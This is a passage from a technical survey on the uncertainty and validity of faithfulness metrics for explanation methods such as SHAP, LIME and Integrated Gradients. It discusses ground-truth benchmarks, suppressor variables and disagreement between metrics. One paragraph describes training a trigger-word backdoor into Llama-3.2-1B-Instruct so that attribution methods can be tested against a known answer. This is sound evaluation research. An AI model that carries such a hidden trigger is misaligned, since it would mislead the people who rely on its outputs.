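| Applications sampled | 0.20/√200 | 0.014 |
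| Reference input | Standard deviation of 0.03, −0.02 and 0.05 | 0.036 |
| Combined | √(0.014² + 0.036²) | 0.039 |

With a coverage factor of 2, the interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.11, so the bank can no longer tell which method is better. Testing more applications would hardly help, because even with a million of them the combined uncertainty would stay at about 0.036.

The budget has no separate line for random seeds. If the explanation method uses a new seed for each application, the standard deviation of 0.20 already includes that randomness, and another line would count it twice. But a single random draw that affects all 200 scores, such as one shared set of background cases for SHAP, needs its own line.

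### How far to trust a spread from three values

A standard deviation calculated from three values is very rough. If the three reference inputs were a random sample from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation would run from about 0.019 to 0.23. The usual correction for so few values raises the coverage factor from 2 to 4.3, which widens the interval for the difference to about −0.14 to 0.20.

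But the bank chose its reference inputs deliberately, so the assumption of a random sample is doubtful. The bank could instead use a Type B evaluation and treat every difference between −0.02 and 0.05 as equally likely. The standard uncertainty is then half the width of that range divided by √3, or 0.020, and the combined value is 0.025. The interval around the midpoint runs from about −0.03 to 0.06. It includes zero, so the bank still can't tell the methods apart, and that result is more informative than the exact width of either interval.

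Whether the bank should divide 0.036 by √3, because it has three results, depends on what it reports. *Using repeated measurements to improve the standard uncertainty*, a Eurachem leaflet for analytical chemists, explains that dividing by the square root of the number of observations is correct in some cases and wrong in others. If the bank reports the result for one reference input and wants to allow for the choice of input, the relevant spread is 0.036. If it reports the average over all three, it could divide and get 0.021, provided it can treat them as a random sample. The average difference is only 0.02, so even the smaller uncertainty would not support the claim that A is better.

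### When the reference input belongs in the budget

If the claim specifies a reference input, that input is part of the definition of the quantity being measured. Suppose the bank wants to know which method better identifies the features that separate a refused applicant from an average one. Then the average applicant is the only correct reference input, and the result is 0.03 with a standard uncertainty of 0.014. The other two results are measurements of different quantities.

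*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) defines faithfulness as the effect of removing pixels under a stated procedure, which replaces them with zeros. It reports the average and standard deviation over three training seeds for each kind of network, so the spread includes variation from retraining but not from the choice of zeros.

Some reference inputs should be treated as separate measurands because the deletion test can favour different explanation methods depending on which input is used. In a linear model, replacing a feature with zero changes the score by the feature's weight times its value, whereas adding random noise changes it by the weight times the noise, regardless of the feature's value. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for linear models, Integrated Gradients is among the best methods on the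 deletion test with zeros, while plain gradients are among the best with uniform noise. This difference comes from the choice of reference input, so more data would not remove it.

The choice of reference input belongs in the uncertainty budget when the claim is not tied to a particular one. If the bank says only that A's explanations are more faithful, each of the three reference inputs is a reasonable way to test the claim, and the spread between the resulting scores is definitional uncertainty.

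Reporting the three results separately is often better than combining them, because a single average would hide that B does better with zeros. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two kinds of perturbation for this reason. As with the claim itself, the bank should decide how to report the results before seeing them.

The same reasoning applies to software defaults. *VARSHAP* (2025) states that its faithfulness correlation used 100 runs, sets of six features, and black or uniform replacement values, so another tester can use the same definition. If a paper gives only the metric's name, readers have to allow for every default it might have used.

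### Carrying uncertainty through to an explanation

Sometimes the uncertainty comes from the data. For instance, an applicant's income may be an estimate, and an error in it affects both the predicted risk and the explanation. JCGM describes two main ways to calculate the effect. One multiplies the uncertainty of each input by how quickly the result changes with that input. The other, the Monte Carlo method, draws many plausible inputs at random and recalculates the result for each.

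Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, compared the formula with simulations on five attribution methods, using a network that reads handwritten digits and another that predicts cars' fuel consumption. They added random noise either to the inputs or to the weights in the last layer. The formula and the simulations agreed well for noise in the weights. For noise in the digit images, they agreed for a method that covers parts of the image but not for the four gradient methods. Under the formula, the variation in the gradient explanations should shrink with the noise, but in the simulations it levelled off.

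The formula assumes that the explanation changes smoothly with the input. But the digit network contains units that switch abruptly between two slopes, so a tiny change in the image can make a gradient jump. When Chiaburu and colleagues removed these units, the levelling-off disappeared. They saw a similar levelling-off with LIME and with a version of SHAP that uses random sampling, both of which give different results when rerun on the same input. Repeated simulation is safer for such methods.

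### Fixed benchmarks and wider claims

NIST addressed a similar problem for AI benchmarks in AI 800-3, a report it published in February 2026. The announcement, *New Report*, distinguishes a model's performance on the particular questions in a benchmark (benchmark accuracy) from its performance on the wider population of similar questions (generalized accuracy). The uncertainty of generalized accuracy is larger because it has to allow for the choice of questions.

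Evaluators often calculate a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST, this method is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST recommends that evaluators state which of the two they want to measure, and notes that asking each question several times can make the estimate more precise.

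If the bank's explanation methods and metric involve no randomness, the score difference of 0.03 is exact for those 200 applications and that reference input. The standard uncertainty of 0.014 applies only to claims about other applications, and only if the 200 are representative of them.

Suppose instead that the difference varies with a standard deviation of 0.10 when the test is rerun on the same application. The variance of 0.04 for single runs (0.20 squared) then consists of 0.01 from rerunning and 0.03 from real differences between applications. For a claim about only these 200 applications, the standard uncertainty is 0.10/√200, or 0.007, and running each test ten times would reduce that to 0.002. For a claim about future applicants, ten runs would reduce the uncertainty only from 0.014 to 0.012, while testing four times as many applications once each would halve it.

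NIST also proposes generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Its researchers tried them on 22 language models and three benchmarks. One group of language models averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks, but their answers to any given question were more consistent on one set than on the other. Mixed models could similarly separate variation in explanation scores that arises because some applications are harder to explain from variation caused by an inconsistent explanation method. But NIST's examples use correct and incorrect answers, and a score such as deletion area would need a model suited to continuous values. The statistics also can't determine which reference input matches the claim.

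### When the result is a category

Some results have no standard deviation because they are categories, such as the main reason for a refusal. In *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) propose extending the Guide to such cases. They developed the framework for a model's predictions and tried it on classifying land cover in satellite images and detecting irregular heartbeats from wearable sensors.

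The framework's uncertainty budget has five sources: errors in the training data, inputs that don't contain enough information to determine the category, the choice of model, the fitting of its parameters, and measurement errors in the new case. The framework expresses the resulting uncertainty as a probability for each category instead of the usual distribution of numerical values.

The same approach could describe an unstable reason for refusing a loan. Suppose a bank retrains its model 25 times, and the top reason for refusing one applicant is debts in 15 models, credit history in six and loan length in four. The estimated probabilities are 0.60, 0.24 and 0.16. Bilson and colleagues would call 0.60 the confidence in the most likely category, which is different from the uncertainty.

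They compare several ways to reduce the probabilities to one number between 0 (complete certainty) and 1 (equal probabilities). One uses only the largest probability and gives 0.60 here. It would also give 0.60 if the other ten models all chose credit history, even though the bank would then have two possible reasons instead of three. Entropy uses all the probabilities, so it distinguishes the two cases, giving 0.86 for three possible reasons and 0.61 for two.

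Metrologists have not agreed on a standard measure, or even on whether assigning a category counts as measurement. The current international vocabulary excludes it and uses the term "examination" instead, while some publications from NIST and New Zealand's measurement laboratory support a broader definition. The committee preparing the next edition of the vocabulary is considering a chapter on the subject.

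## Testing a metric where the answer is known

A tester can check a faithfulness metric on explanations already known to be right or wrong. If the metric scores a wrong explanation above a right one, the tester has little reason to trust it on a bank's real model.

The three-feature risk model used earlier can serve as a small example because its formula is known. Suppose the application contains a fourth feature, x4, that the formula ignores. A rationale naming only x4 is wrong. Removing x4 leaves the risk at 0.9, so the rationale's comprehensiveness is 0. Keeping only x4 lowers the risk to 0.1, so its sufficiency is 0.8. These are the worst possible values, so both metrics pass this test.

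Even a visible formula does not fully determine the correct scores. It shows that x4 should get 0, but whether the two credit bureaus' reports should get 0.3 each or 0 each depends on what the scores are meant to measure.

Most benchmarks with known answers score explanation methods directly against the answer, rather than testing metrics. This works only if the model uses the features that the benchmark's designers intended it to use.

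### Shapes hidden in noise

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) generated small images of T-shaped and L-shaped Tetris pieces against a noisy background. They placed the pieces themselves, so they knew which pixels carried information about the class. In the simplest task, one class has a T near the top left and the other has an L near the bottom right. In another, the pieces move and rotate. In a third, every image contains both pieces, and the class depends on whether they differ from the background in the same direction or in opposite directions. A fourth task multiplies the pieces with the background instead of adding them.

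Each task had three backgrounds: independent random pixels, smoothed noise in which neighbouring pixels are correlated, and ImageNet photographs. This made 12 datasets of 40,000 images each. The researchers trained up to three types of model on each dataset, aimed for at least 80% accuracy, and applied 16 explanation methods.

One of their scores, precision, is the share of top-ranked pixels that are informative, counting only as many top-ranked pixels as there are informative ones in the image. In the simplest task, the two locations cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels, ignoring the blurred edges, so a random map would score about 0.125. The other score measures how far the attribution would have to move across the image to match the informative pixels.

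Clark and colleagues also scored four maps made without the model. One came from a Laplace filter, which marks edges. On backgrounds of smoothed noise, the filter beat nearly all the explanation methods when the pieces moved around and when both pieces appeared together. Most methods also did worse on these backgrounds than on backgrounds of independent pixels.

Clark and colleagues treat these results as evidence against the explanation methods. The edge filter's high score also points to a weakness in the benchmark, which rewards finding the piece whether or not the model used those pixels. The filter gives the same map whatever the model does, so it can be faithful only by coincidence. The researchers acknowledge that a model might use only part of a piece, and they chose scores that penalize missing pixels less than false ones.

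*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) presented a prototype platform for running such benchmarks. A user submits the code of an explanation method, and the platform runs it on hidden test images and posts the scores on a leaderboard. The platform adds a third score, the share of the total attribution that falls on informative pixels. A method that highlights half of a piece and nothing else gets a perfect score of 1. In 2024 the prototype had run only the XAI-TRIS datasets, and the researchers planned to host it at the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), Germany's national metrology institute.

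### Built scenes and artificial lesions

Other benchmarks look more like real tasks. CLEVR-XAI pairs computer-generated scenes of simple objects with questions, such as what colour a particular sphere is. The correct explanation is the set of objects the question is about. According to *EXACT*, work on CLEVR-XAI showed that a model's accuracy affects the scores of its explanations, so a bad score may be partly due to the model.

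The EXACT platform is also meant to include brain scans from 1,007 healthy adults, to which researchers added three to five artificial lesions per image. The model has to tell round lesions from irregular ones, and a correct explanation should highlight the lesion pixels. Models with more pre-training, or with pre-training on the same kind of scan, produced explanations that matched the lesions better.

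In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) placed geometric shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. In the balanced version, every shape appeared equally often with every background. In the imbalanced version, some shapes appeared mostly with particular backgrounds, which gave the model a shortcut. The table shows how much of the attribution from Integrated Gradients fell inside the shape.

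| Model | Balanced images | Imbalanced images |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 95% | 53% |
| Vision transformer | 68% | 49% |

The drop for the convolutional network is what a faithful method should show if that network had learned the shortcut. The transformer's 68% on balanced images is harder to interpret. The background in those images contained no information about the class, but the transformer may still have used it, or the method may have put the attribution in the wrong place. Lee and colleagues suspect the cause is the transformer rather than the method, because the transformer has no built-in preference for combining neighbouring pixels. The benchmark can't show which explanation is right, because its designers controlled the images but not what the model learned from them.

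### Networks with weights set by hand

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, showed that the features a network uses can differ greatly from the informative features in its training data. They trained a network on images with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but their test indicated that it used only the objects at the edge. If a benchmark had treated the objects in both places as the right answer, a correct explanation would have scored lower for leaving out the centre.

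They therefore designed both the data and the network, and set the network's weights by hand. The network detects a few preset colours, counts the pixels of each and reports the most common colour. Every pixel of the winning colour raises the result by the same amount, every pixel of a rival colour counts against it, and the background has no effect. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, which makes it about the size of a small image classifier.

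Some explanation methods failed for reasons that would be hard to spot on a real model. Integrated Gradients failed when it used black as its reference input but passed when it used the true background, a nearly black grey (20 on a scale of 0 to 255). DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often failed to distinguish those that counted for the answer from those that counted against it.

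Zhang and colleagues then used the network to test the metrics. They ranked the explanation methods by how well they matched the known answer, ranked them again with each metric, and correlated each metric's ranking with the first. They repeated the test with a version of the network that responds unpredictably to colours outside its design, as a trained network might.

| Metric | Correlation with the true ranking, predictable network | Correlation, unpredictable network |
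|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N, a relative of faithfulness correlation | 0.81 | 0.65 |

On the unpredictable network, the insertion ranking was essentially unrelated to the true ranking. This supports the objection to unfamiliar inputs more directly than the earlier experiments on photographs did, because here the researchers knew which explanations were right. The correlations were calculated from only a few explanation methods, so the smaller differences between them mean little.

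Insertion reached only 0.42 on the predictable network, and unfamiliar inputs do not explain why. Part of the gap may arise because all pixels of a colour are equally important in the known answer, while insertion gives higher scores to orders that restore the result early.

### Unit tests for explanation methods

Software engineers use unit tests to check one small behaviour at a time. Lee and colleagues did the same for attribution methods by pairing simple datasets with small networks built by hand. One network adds up weighted features. Another handles conflicts, where one feature cancels the effect of a second, much as a normal temperature is less reassuring when a patient has taken a fever-reducing drug. A third computes a logical OR. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data for comparison.

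The table gives the mean squared error of the attributions, first for the hand-built network and then for the trained one. Lower is better.

| Method | Weighted sum | Conflicting features | Logical OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.000 / 0.034 |
| Gradient times input | 0.000 / 0.006 | 0.175 / 0.108 | 3.287 / 0.066 |
| Shapley values, by sampling | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.010 / 0.034 |
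| KernelSHAP, a faster approximation | 0.000 / 0.002 | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.352 / 0.180 |

All four are nearly perfect on the weighted sum, so a developer who tested only linear models would have no reason to prefer one.

XAI-Units derives its correct attributions by resetting features to a reference value, usually zero, and recording the effect on the output. These attributions therefore depend on one particular view of what an attribution means. A method that divides the joint effect of several features differently could score lower without being wrong about the model.

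Unit tests are also good at finding software faults. In one test, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they cannot affect the prediction and should get no attribution. The Captum library's version of DeepLIFT, a method that compares the network's activity with its activity on a reference input, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a normalization step at a different point from the one DeepLIFT's designers had recommended. When they corrected this, the error fell to zero. On an ordinary model, a user would probably have blamed the model or the method rather than the software.

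### A feature that only cancels noise

The most serious dispute about known answers concerns suppressor variables. A suppressor has no statistical association with what the model predicts, but it helps the model by removing noise from another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model can predict the disease better by correcting each reading for the patient's age.

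The simplest case has a target Y and a nuisance feature X2 that is independent of Y. The other feature is X1 = Y − X2. The best model adds the two features, because X1 + X2 = Y. For example, if Y is 1 and X2 is 2, then X1 is −1 and the model outputs −1 + 2 = 1.

| Change | New X1 | New X2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Tester sets X2 to 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Tester sets X1 to 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
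| X2 falls to 0 in the world | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Removing X2 changes the output by 2, while removing X1 changes it by only 1. A metric that measures the size of the change therefore rates X2 as twice as important, even though X2 alone gives no information about Y.

The last row shows why the result looks odd. If X2 really fell to 0, X1 would rise to 1 and the output would stay the same, but the removal test holds X1 fixed, which breaks the link between the two features.

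Retraining does not avoid the problem. Suppose Y is equally often 1 or −1, and X2 is equally often −2, 0 or 2. A model that uses both features is always right. Its accuracy falls to 67% if the tester sets X2 to 0 without retraining, and 67% is also the best possible accuracy for a new model trained on X1 alone. ROAR would therefore give a good score to an explanation that names X2, even though a model trained on X2 alone would be right only half the time.

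Haufe and colleagues propose that a feature should be marked as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, a requirement they call the statistical association property. They report that LIME, Integrated Gradients, counterfactuals and both common versions of SHAP violate it. Even the weights of a simple model can be misread in the same way. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes a linear model with weights of 1 and −1. Readers could infer from these weights that both features contribute equally, although the second only removes a disturbance from the first.

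### What naming the suppressor is good for

Haufe and colleagues conclude that current attribution methods, and the removal metrics that give them high scores, are unreliable for several uses of explanations, such as checking a model against expert knowledge. A doctor who knows that a disease does not depend on age might reject a sound model because its explanation highlights age.

Explanations are also used for scientific discovery. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. A model that corrects for sex diagnoses better, but a clinician who sees sex in the explanation may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adds that attribution methods do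 not distinguish suppressors, such as sex in this example, from confounders, which do influence the target.

The requirement also matters for discrimination audits. A hiring model might put weight on sex because sex helps it predict performance, or because the model is removing the effect of sex from another feature. Haufe and colleagues point out that an attribution alone does not show which reason applies.

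But the model's function does depend on X2. If a fault in a hospital's database replaced every X2 with 0, the patient in the example would get an output of −1 instead of 1. An engineer looking for the cause needs an explanation that names X2. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want to know every feature a model uses, for instance to remove the unused ones. A US lender has a similar need because it must describe the factors its model actually scored.

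*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) tested two versions of Shapley values. The choice between them is closely related to the issue of suppressors, though the paper does not discuss suppressors by name. One version breaks the links between features when it fills in an absent feature, so only features that the model uses can get credit. The other fills in the absent feature with values that fit the known features, which also gives credit to correlated features.

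Chen and colleagues first trained a model on loans from Lending Club. For each applicant, they took up to ten of the features that each version ranked highest and set them to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much more when they used the rankings from the version that breaks the links between features. In a second experiment, they used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The version that keeps the links found more of the 40. They conclude that the version that breaks the links suits questions about a particular model, while the one that keeps them suits questions about the world.

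However, keeping the links doesn't stop suppressors from getting credit. With the same distribution of values as before, the version that breaks the links gives X1 a value of −1 and X2 a value of 2. The version that keeps them gives each feature 0.5, half the credit, because neither feature alone changes the expected output and the two together raise it from 0 to 1.

Haufe and colleagues instead recommend Pattern, which relates the model's output to each feature separately. In the example, the output is uncorrelated with X2, so Pattern gives X2 no importance. That is correct for a researcher looking for signs of the disease but wrong for the engineer with the faulty database.

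If faithfulness means accuracy about what the model did, an attribution that names X2 is faithful. A poor score on XAI-TRIS with smoothed backgrounds is therefore weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because a model may well use the surrounding pixels to cancel the noise. The benchmark instead tests whether an attribution finds features that carry information about the class. Haufe and colleagues have a stronger case when they object to reading a faithful attribution as a finding about the disease. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) makes a related criticism of Chen and colleagues, that being true to the model separates the model from the setting where people use it and makes its effect on real populations harder to judge.

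### Tests that need only part of the answer

Testers don't need a complete answer if they know that some explanations must be bad. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared nine real explanation methods with three dummies: a map of random numbers, an edge filter, and a blob always in the middle of the image. They scored all 12 with 14 metrics, on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 2,000 smaller images from the CIFAR-10 collection.

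No faithfulness metric consistently ranked all three dummy explanations near the bottom. Two deletion metrics ranked the random map well on one network, possibly because scattered black pixels disrupt that network wherever they fall. Another metric ranked the blob best on one dataset and worst on the other.

The random map is the clearest of these tests. A central blob may cover much of what the model used, because photographers usually put their subject in the middle, and an edge filter may trace the object's outline. A metric that gives either a middling score is therefore not necessarily wrong. But a metric that scores random numbers above every serious explanation method has a problem, at least for that model and dataset.

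A second kind of partial test changes the model. If a tester replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, a faithful explanation should usually change, because the computation has changed. Zhang and colleagues trace this check to work by Adebayo and others in 2018. Stassin and colleagues found that the check correctly gave bad scores to the edge filter and the central blob, which do not depend on the weights. But it gave the random map a good score, because that map is different every time. A tester can guard against this by first rerunning the explanation on the unchanged model and measuring how much it varies.

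Passing the weight test is also weak evidence of accuracy. Suppose an explanation method computes the weights of a linear model correctly but swaps the labels of X1 and X2. If the true weights change from 3 and 1 to 0.5 and −2, the explanation changes too, so the method passes even though both explanations are wrong.

MetaQuantus, from the developers of the Quantus package, applies similar reasoning to the metrics themselves. A good metric's score should stay nearly the same under trivial noise but change when the input or the model is disrupted. For example, a metric would meet both demands if it scored an explanation 0.43, then 0.42 after trivial noise was added, and 0.05 after the model's weights were scrambled.

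These demands concern reliability more than validity, because a metric with a constant error could meet both. They also require someone to decide which changes are trivial. In the three-feature model, suppose the two bureaus' reports take the values 0.50 and 0.49. A small increase in the first would raise the risk, but a small increase in the second would not. If noise turns the 0.49 into 0.51, the reverse is true, so a metric for claims about the effect of small increases should change.

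### From small reference models to large trained ones

A method that succeeds on a hand-built network may not work on a large trained model. Zhang and colleagues treat failure on their network as proof that a method is not reliable on every network of that type, but they treat success as evidence about only the network tested. Haufe and colleagues likewise regard benchmarks as partial validation that is most useful for finding counterexamples.

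A failure on a hand-built network may not carry over to trained ones either. In the test with conflicting features, Integrated Gradients' error was about three times as large on the hand-built network as on the trained one. The conflict set the gradients inside the hand-built network to zero, so neither feature got any attribution. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the conflict over many units, which would make the problem milder. In another of their tests, the hand-built network understated the problem. That test measured how much an attribution changes after a tiny change to the input (lower is better), and gradient times input scored 1.9 on the hand-built network but 96.6 on trained ones.

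One compromise is to train a known behaviour into an existing model. Lee and colleagues further trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters, to give one fixed reply whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt, so the trigger word is the correct explanation for that reply. They made two versions. The second responded to the trigger word more reliably but lost more of its ability at other tasks.

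| Method | Share of attribution on the trigger, first version | Share, more reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one token at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley values, by sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The methods ranked in the same order in both versions, but their scores were very different. Rankings may therefore carry over between closely related models, though both versions came from the same small model. A trigger word is also an unusually simple reason for an output, and removing one token at a time is an ideal way to find it.

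Researchers test language models by planting an influence and checking whether the model's explanation of itself mentions it. A bank could run a similar test on a copy of its credit model. It might train the copy to refuse any application submitted on a Tuesday, then check that its metric gives higher scores to explanations that mention the day. Unlike a hand-built network, the copy would have the same size and design as the real model. But the real model's decisions probably depend on dozens of related features, and a metric that works for the Tuesday rule may not work for those.

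## When metrics rank explanations differently

A bank that does not fully trust any one metric may score its explanation methods with several, and the metrics may rank the methods differently. For example, LIME may get the better deletion score and SHAP the better insertion score. This is easy to confuse with disagreement between the explanations themselves, as when LIME names an applicant's debts as the most important feature in a decision and SHAP names loan length. Either kind of disagreement can happen without the other. If SHAP's explanation differed from LIME's for every applicant and was right each time, every valid metric would still rank SHAP first.

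### When explanation methods name different features

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used tools such as LIME and SHAP at work. Of these, 21 had seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and in which direction each feature pushed the prediction.

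Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. Suppose two methods each list the four most important features in a refusal.

| Position | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debts raised the risk | Debts lowered the risk |
| 2 | Loan length raised it | Income lowered it |
| 3 | Income lowered it | Loan length raised it |
| 4 | Credit use raised it | Recent inquiries raised it |

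Three of the four features appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 0.75. Only debts have the same position in both, so rank agreement is 0.25. Loan length and income have the same direction in both, so sign agreement is 0.5. No feature has the same position and direction in both, so signed rank agreement is 0. Two other measures compare the order of any set of features the user chooses.

These values mean little unless they are compared with chance. For a network that predicted criminal risk scores, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71. The results for news articles are clearer. They compared the top 11 words from sentences of about 44 words, and rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For photographs, the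 result depended on whether the methods scored regions or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP scored regions and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods make different claims, but users still have to choose between them. In 86% of responses to a survey by Krishna and colleagues, people either applied an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. A trustworthy metric would give them a better basis for choosing.

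### Measuring agreement between rankings

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. Suppose one metric ranks four explanation methods a, b, c, d and another ranks them c, a, d, b. Both put a above b, a above d and c above d, but they order the other three pairs differently. Tau is the number of pairs ordered the same way minus the number ordered differently, divided by the total number of pairs, so here it is (3 − 3)/6 = 0. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Spearman's correlation uses the number of places each method moves, and is also 0 in this example.

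High agreement between two metrics can arise by chance when they rank only a few methods. With four methods, two unrelated metrics would rank at least five of the six pairs in the same order about one time in six.

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among many rankings at once. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means all the rankings are identical and 0 means they agree no more than random ones.

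Researchers have borrowed two further ideas from psychological testing. Inter-rater reliability measures how closely different examiners agree when they rank the same candidates. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) treats each image as an examiner and the explanation methods as the candidates, so a metric with high inter-rater reliability ranks the methods in nearly the same order on every image. Internal consistency measures how closely results agree across different exam questions about the same ability. Here the metrics take the place of the questions, so if deletion and insertion both measure faithfulness, an explanation that does well on one should tend to do well on the other.

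### The studies that first measured the problem

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied these ideas to a small network that sorts CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. They scored four explanation methods and an edge filter on 10,000 test images, using three metrics. For two of the metrics, they removed up to 100 of an image's 1,024 pixels and recorded the average fall in the model's confidence, starting with the most important pixels for one metric and the least important for the other. For the third, they removed single pixels and correlated the resulting falls in confidence with the pixels' attributions.

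The highest alpha for any metric was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge filter. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The metrics also correlated only weakly with each other. Across images, the correlation between the single-pixel metric and the one that removed the most important pixels first ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for a plain gradient method.

Even averaged over all 10,000 images, scores from the two removal orders ranked the methods differently. Gradient times input and SHAP scored best when the most important pixels were removed first. When the least important pixels were removed first, the edge filter was among the best and gradient times input came last.

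Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, worked at the bank Capital One and used tabular data, including German credit applications. They explained logistic regressions and small neural networks on five datasets, combining three explanation methods with four kinds of reference input. They compared these metrics:

- the prediction gap on important features, which OpenXAI also computes
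- the area under an ablation curve, which tracks the model's performance as the tester disturbs features in order of importance
- bottleneck distance, which compares the overall shape of one method's set of explanations with the shapes of the other methods' sets

Barr and colleagues found little consensus among the metrics when they correlated the full rankings, but their lists of the three best explanations for each dataset seem to agree more. The prediction gap and the ablation curve have the same top three in the same order on all five datasets, and only bottleneck distance differs. If those lists are correct, the two perturbation metrics disagree mainly about lower-ranked explanations, which matters less to a bank that needs only the best one.

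Duan, Li and colleagues, in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, ranked eight methods in 26 test cases. The cases combined six image networks, four datasets and two metrics, one removing the most important pixels first and the other the least important. The researchers counted a Spearman correlation above 0.8 as strong.

| What differed between the two rankings | Strong correlations |
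|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| The metric | 0 of 9 |

Only the last row shows metrics disagreeing. In the other rows, the metric stayed the same, and the best explanation method may really differ between networks or datasets. The threshold is also strict. If one of eight methods fell from first place to fifth and the rest kept their order, the correlation would be 0.76.

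Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger benchmark in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, with 17 explanation methods, 20 metrics and nine datasets of images, 3D scans and point clouds (sets of points that outline an object in space). They tested whether a method's ranks under different metrics were closer together than random ranks. On images, they were significantly closer in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients (a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many reference inputs), but in only about 27% of cases for four other methods, including gradient times input.

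A test on so few ranks can easily miss moderate agreement, so the ranks in the remaining cases may not be random. Metrics can also agree on a low rank. Nine of the 11 faithfulness metrics put KernelSHAP 13th or lower on images.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) tests ten metrics and five explanation methods on three collections of satellite and aerial images. In these images, a class like forest or farmland may cover most of the picture, which makes several metrics designed for ordinary photographs unreliable. In one example, covering part of a field with a black patch raised the model's confidence in farmland from 0.90 to 0.99. If the labelled region fills the whole image, a metric that counts how many top-ranked pixels fall inside it gives every heatmap a perfect score. In an image that was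 almost entirely forest, a sparseness metric gave 0.08 to a heatmap that covered the trees evenly and 0.47 to one that picked out a small area.

Klotz and colleagues found that robustness and randomization metrics were more stable. Robustness metrics measure how an explanation responds to slight noise, and randomization metrics measure how it responds to changes in the model or the class, so neither can replace a faithfulness metric.

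Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, studied uncertainty attributions, which show which features contributed to a model's uncertainty rather than to its prediction. Two of their metrics are both meant to measure whether uncertainty about a feature appears in that feature's attribution. One pushes a feature far outside its usual range and checks whether it rises in the ranking. The other compares the attribution with a mathematical approximation of how uncertainty spreads through the model. On wine-quality data, the correlations between the two metrics were between −0.11 and 0.09 when computed across cases for each explanation method separately.

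The average scores for the same wine data agree better, with LIME and sampled Shapley values having worse averages than the other three methods on both metrics. Two metrics can therefore agree about which methods are weak even when their scores for individual cases are unrelated. On images of handwritten digits, the averages disagreed too. With one of the two techniques for estimating uncertainty, the method with the best average on one version of the approximation metric had the worst average on the ranking metric.

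Schiller and colleagues regard the two metrics as complementary. They may be right, but a metric that measured nothing would also have a near-zero correlation with any other metric.

Another check, inter-method reliability, measures whether the images that score well under one explanation method also score well under the others. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) expects high values because the methods all explain the same model. Schiller and colleagues consider low values normal because the methods work differently. Their view seems more reasonable, since LIME might explain one image well and Integrated Gradients another, and a valid metric should reflect that difference.

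### Where rankings hold steady

Duan and colleagues saved copies of a network after 50, 100, 150 and 200 training passes through a set of satellite images. The rankings of the explanation methods hardly changed across the last three copies, and the rankings for the copy from pass 50 differed only slightly more.

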